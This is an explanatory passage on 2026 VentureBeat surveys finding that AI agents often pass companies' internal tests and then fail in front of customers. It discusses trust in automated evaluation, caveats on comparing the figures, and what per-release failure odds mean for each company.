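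In a June 2026 survey by the news site VentureBeat, half of the respondents whose companies run evaluations reported that an AI agent or feature had passed internal tests and then failed in front of a customer within the past 12 months. One in four had seen this more than once, according to *Enterprise AI is entering an evaluation gap*. The 157 respondents worked at companies with at least 100 employees and chose to take part, so VentureBeat calls the findings directional, not precise.

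VentureBeat (2026) reports that only one company in 20 fully trusted automated evaluation in June. By July that share had nearly tripled, while the share with customer-facing failures stayed just under half. VentureBeat's *Agentic reliability and evaluations* attributes the rise mainly to companies that hadn't yet had such a failure, so the greater trust is weak evidence that the tests had improved.

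In October, 42% of respondents who test AI before release said their tests had missed failures, and about half of those failures reached customers. *How to catch AI privacy violations in data pipelines and agent workflows* (Kota, 2026) reports this and the earlier results as a range of roughly 42% to 52%. But the June figure counts only failures that customers saw, while the 42% also includes failures that never reached them, so comparing the two can't show whether testing got better or worse.

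All these percentages are shares of companies, not of releases. If a company releases 20 AI features a year and each independently has a 3.4% chance of passing its tests and then failing a customer, the company has a 50% chance of at least one such failure.
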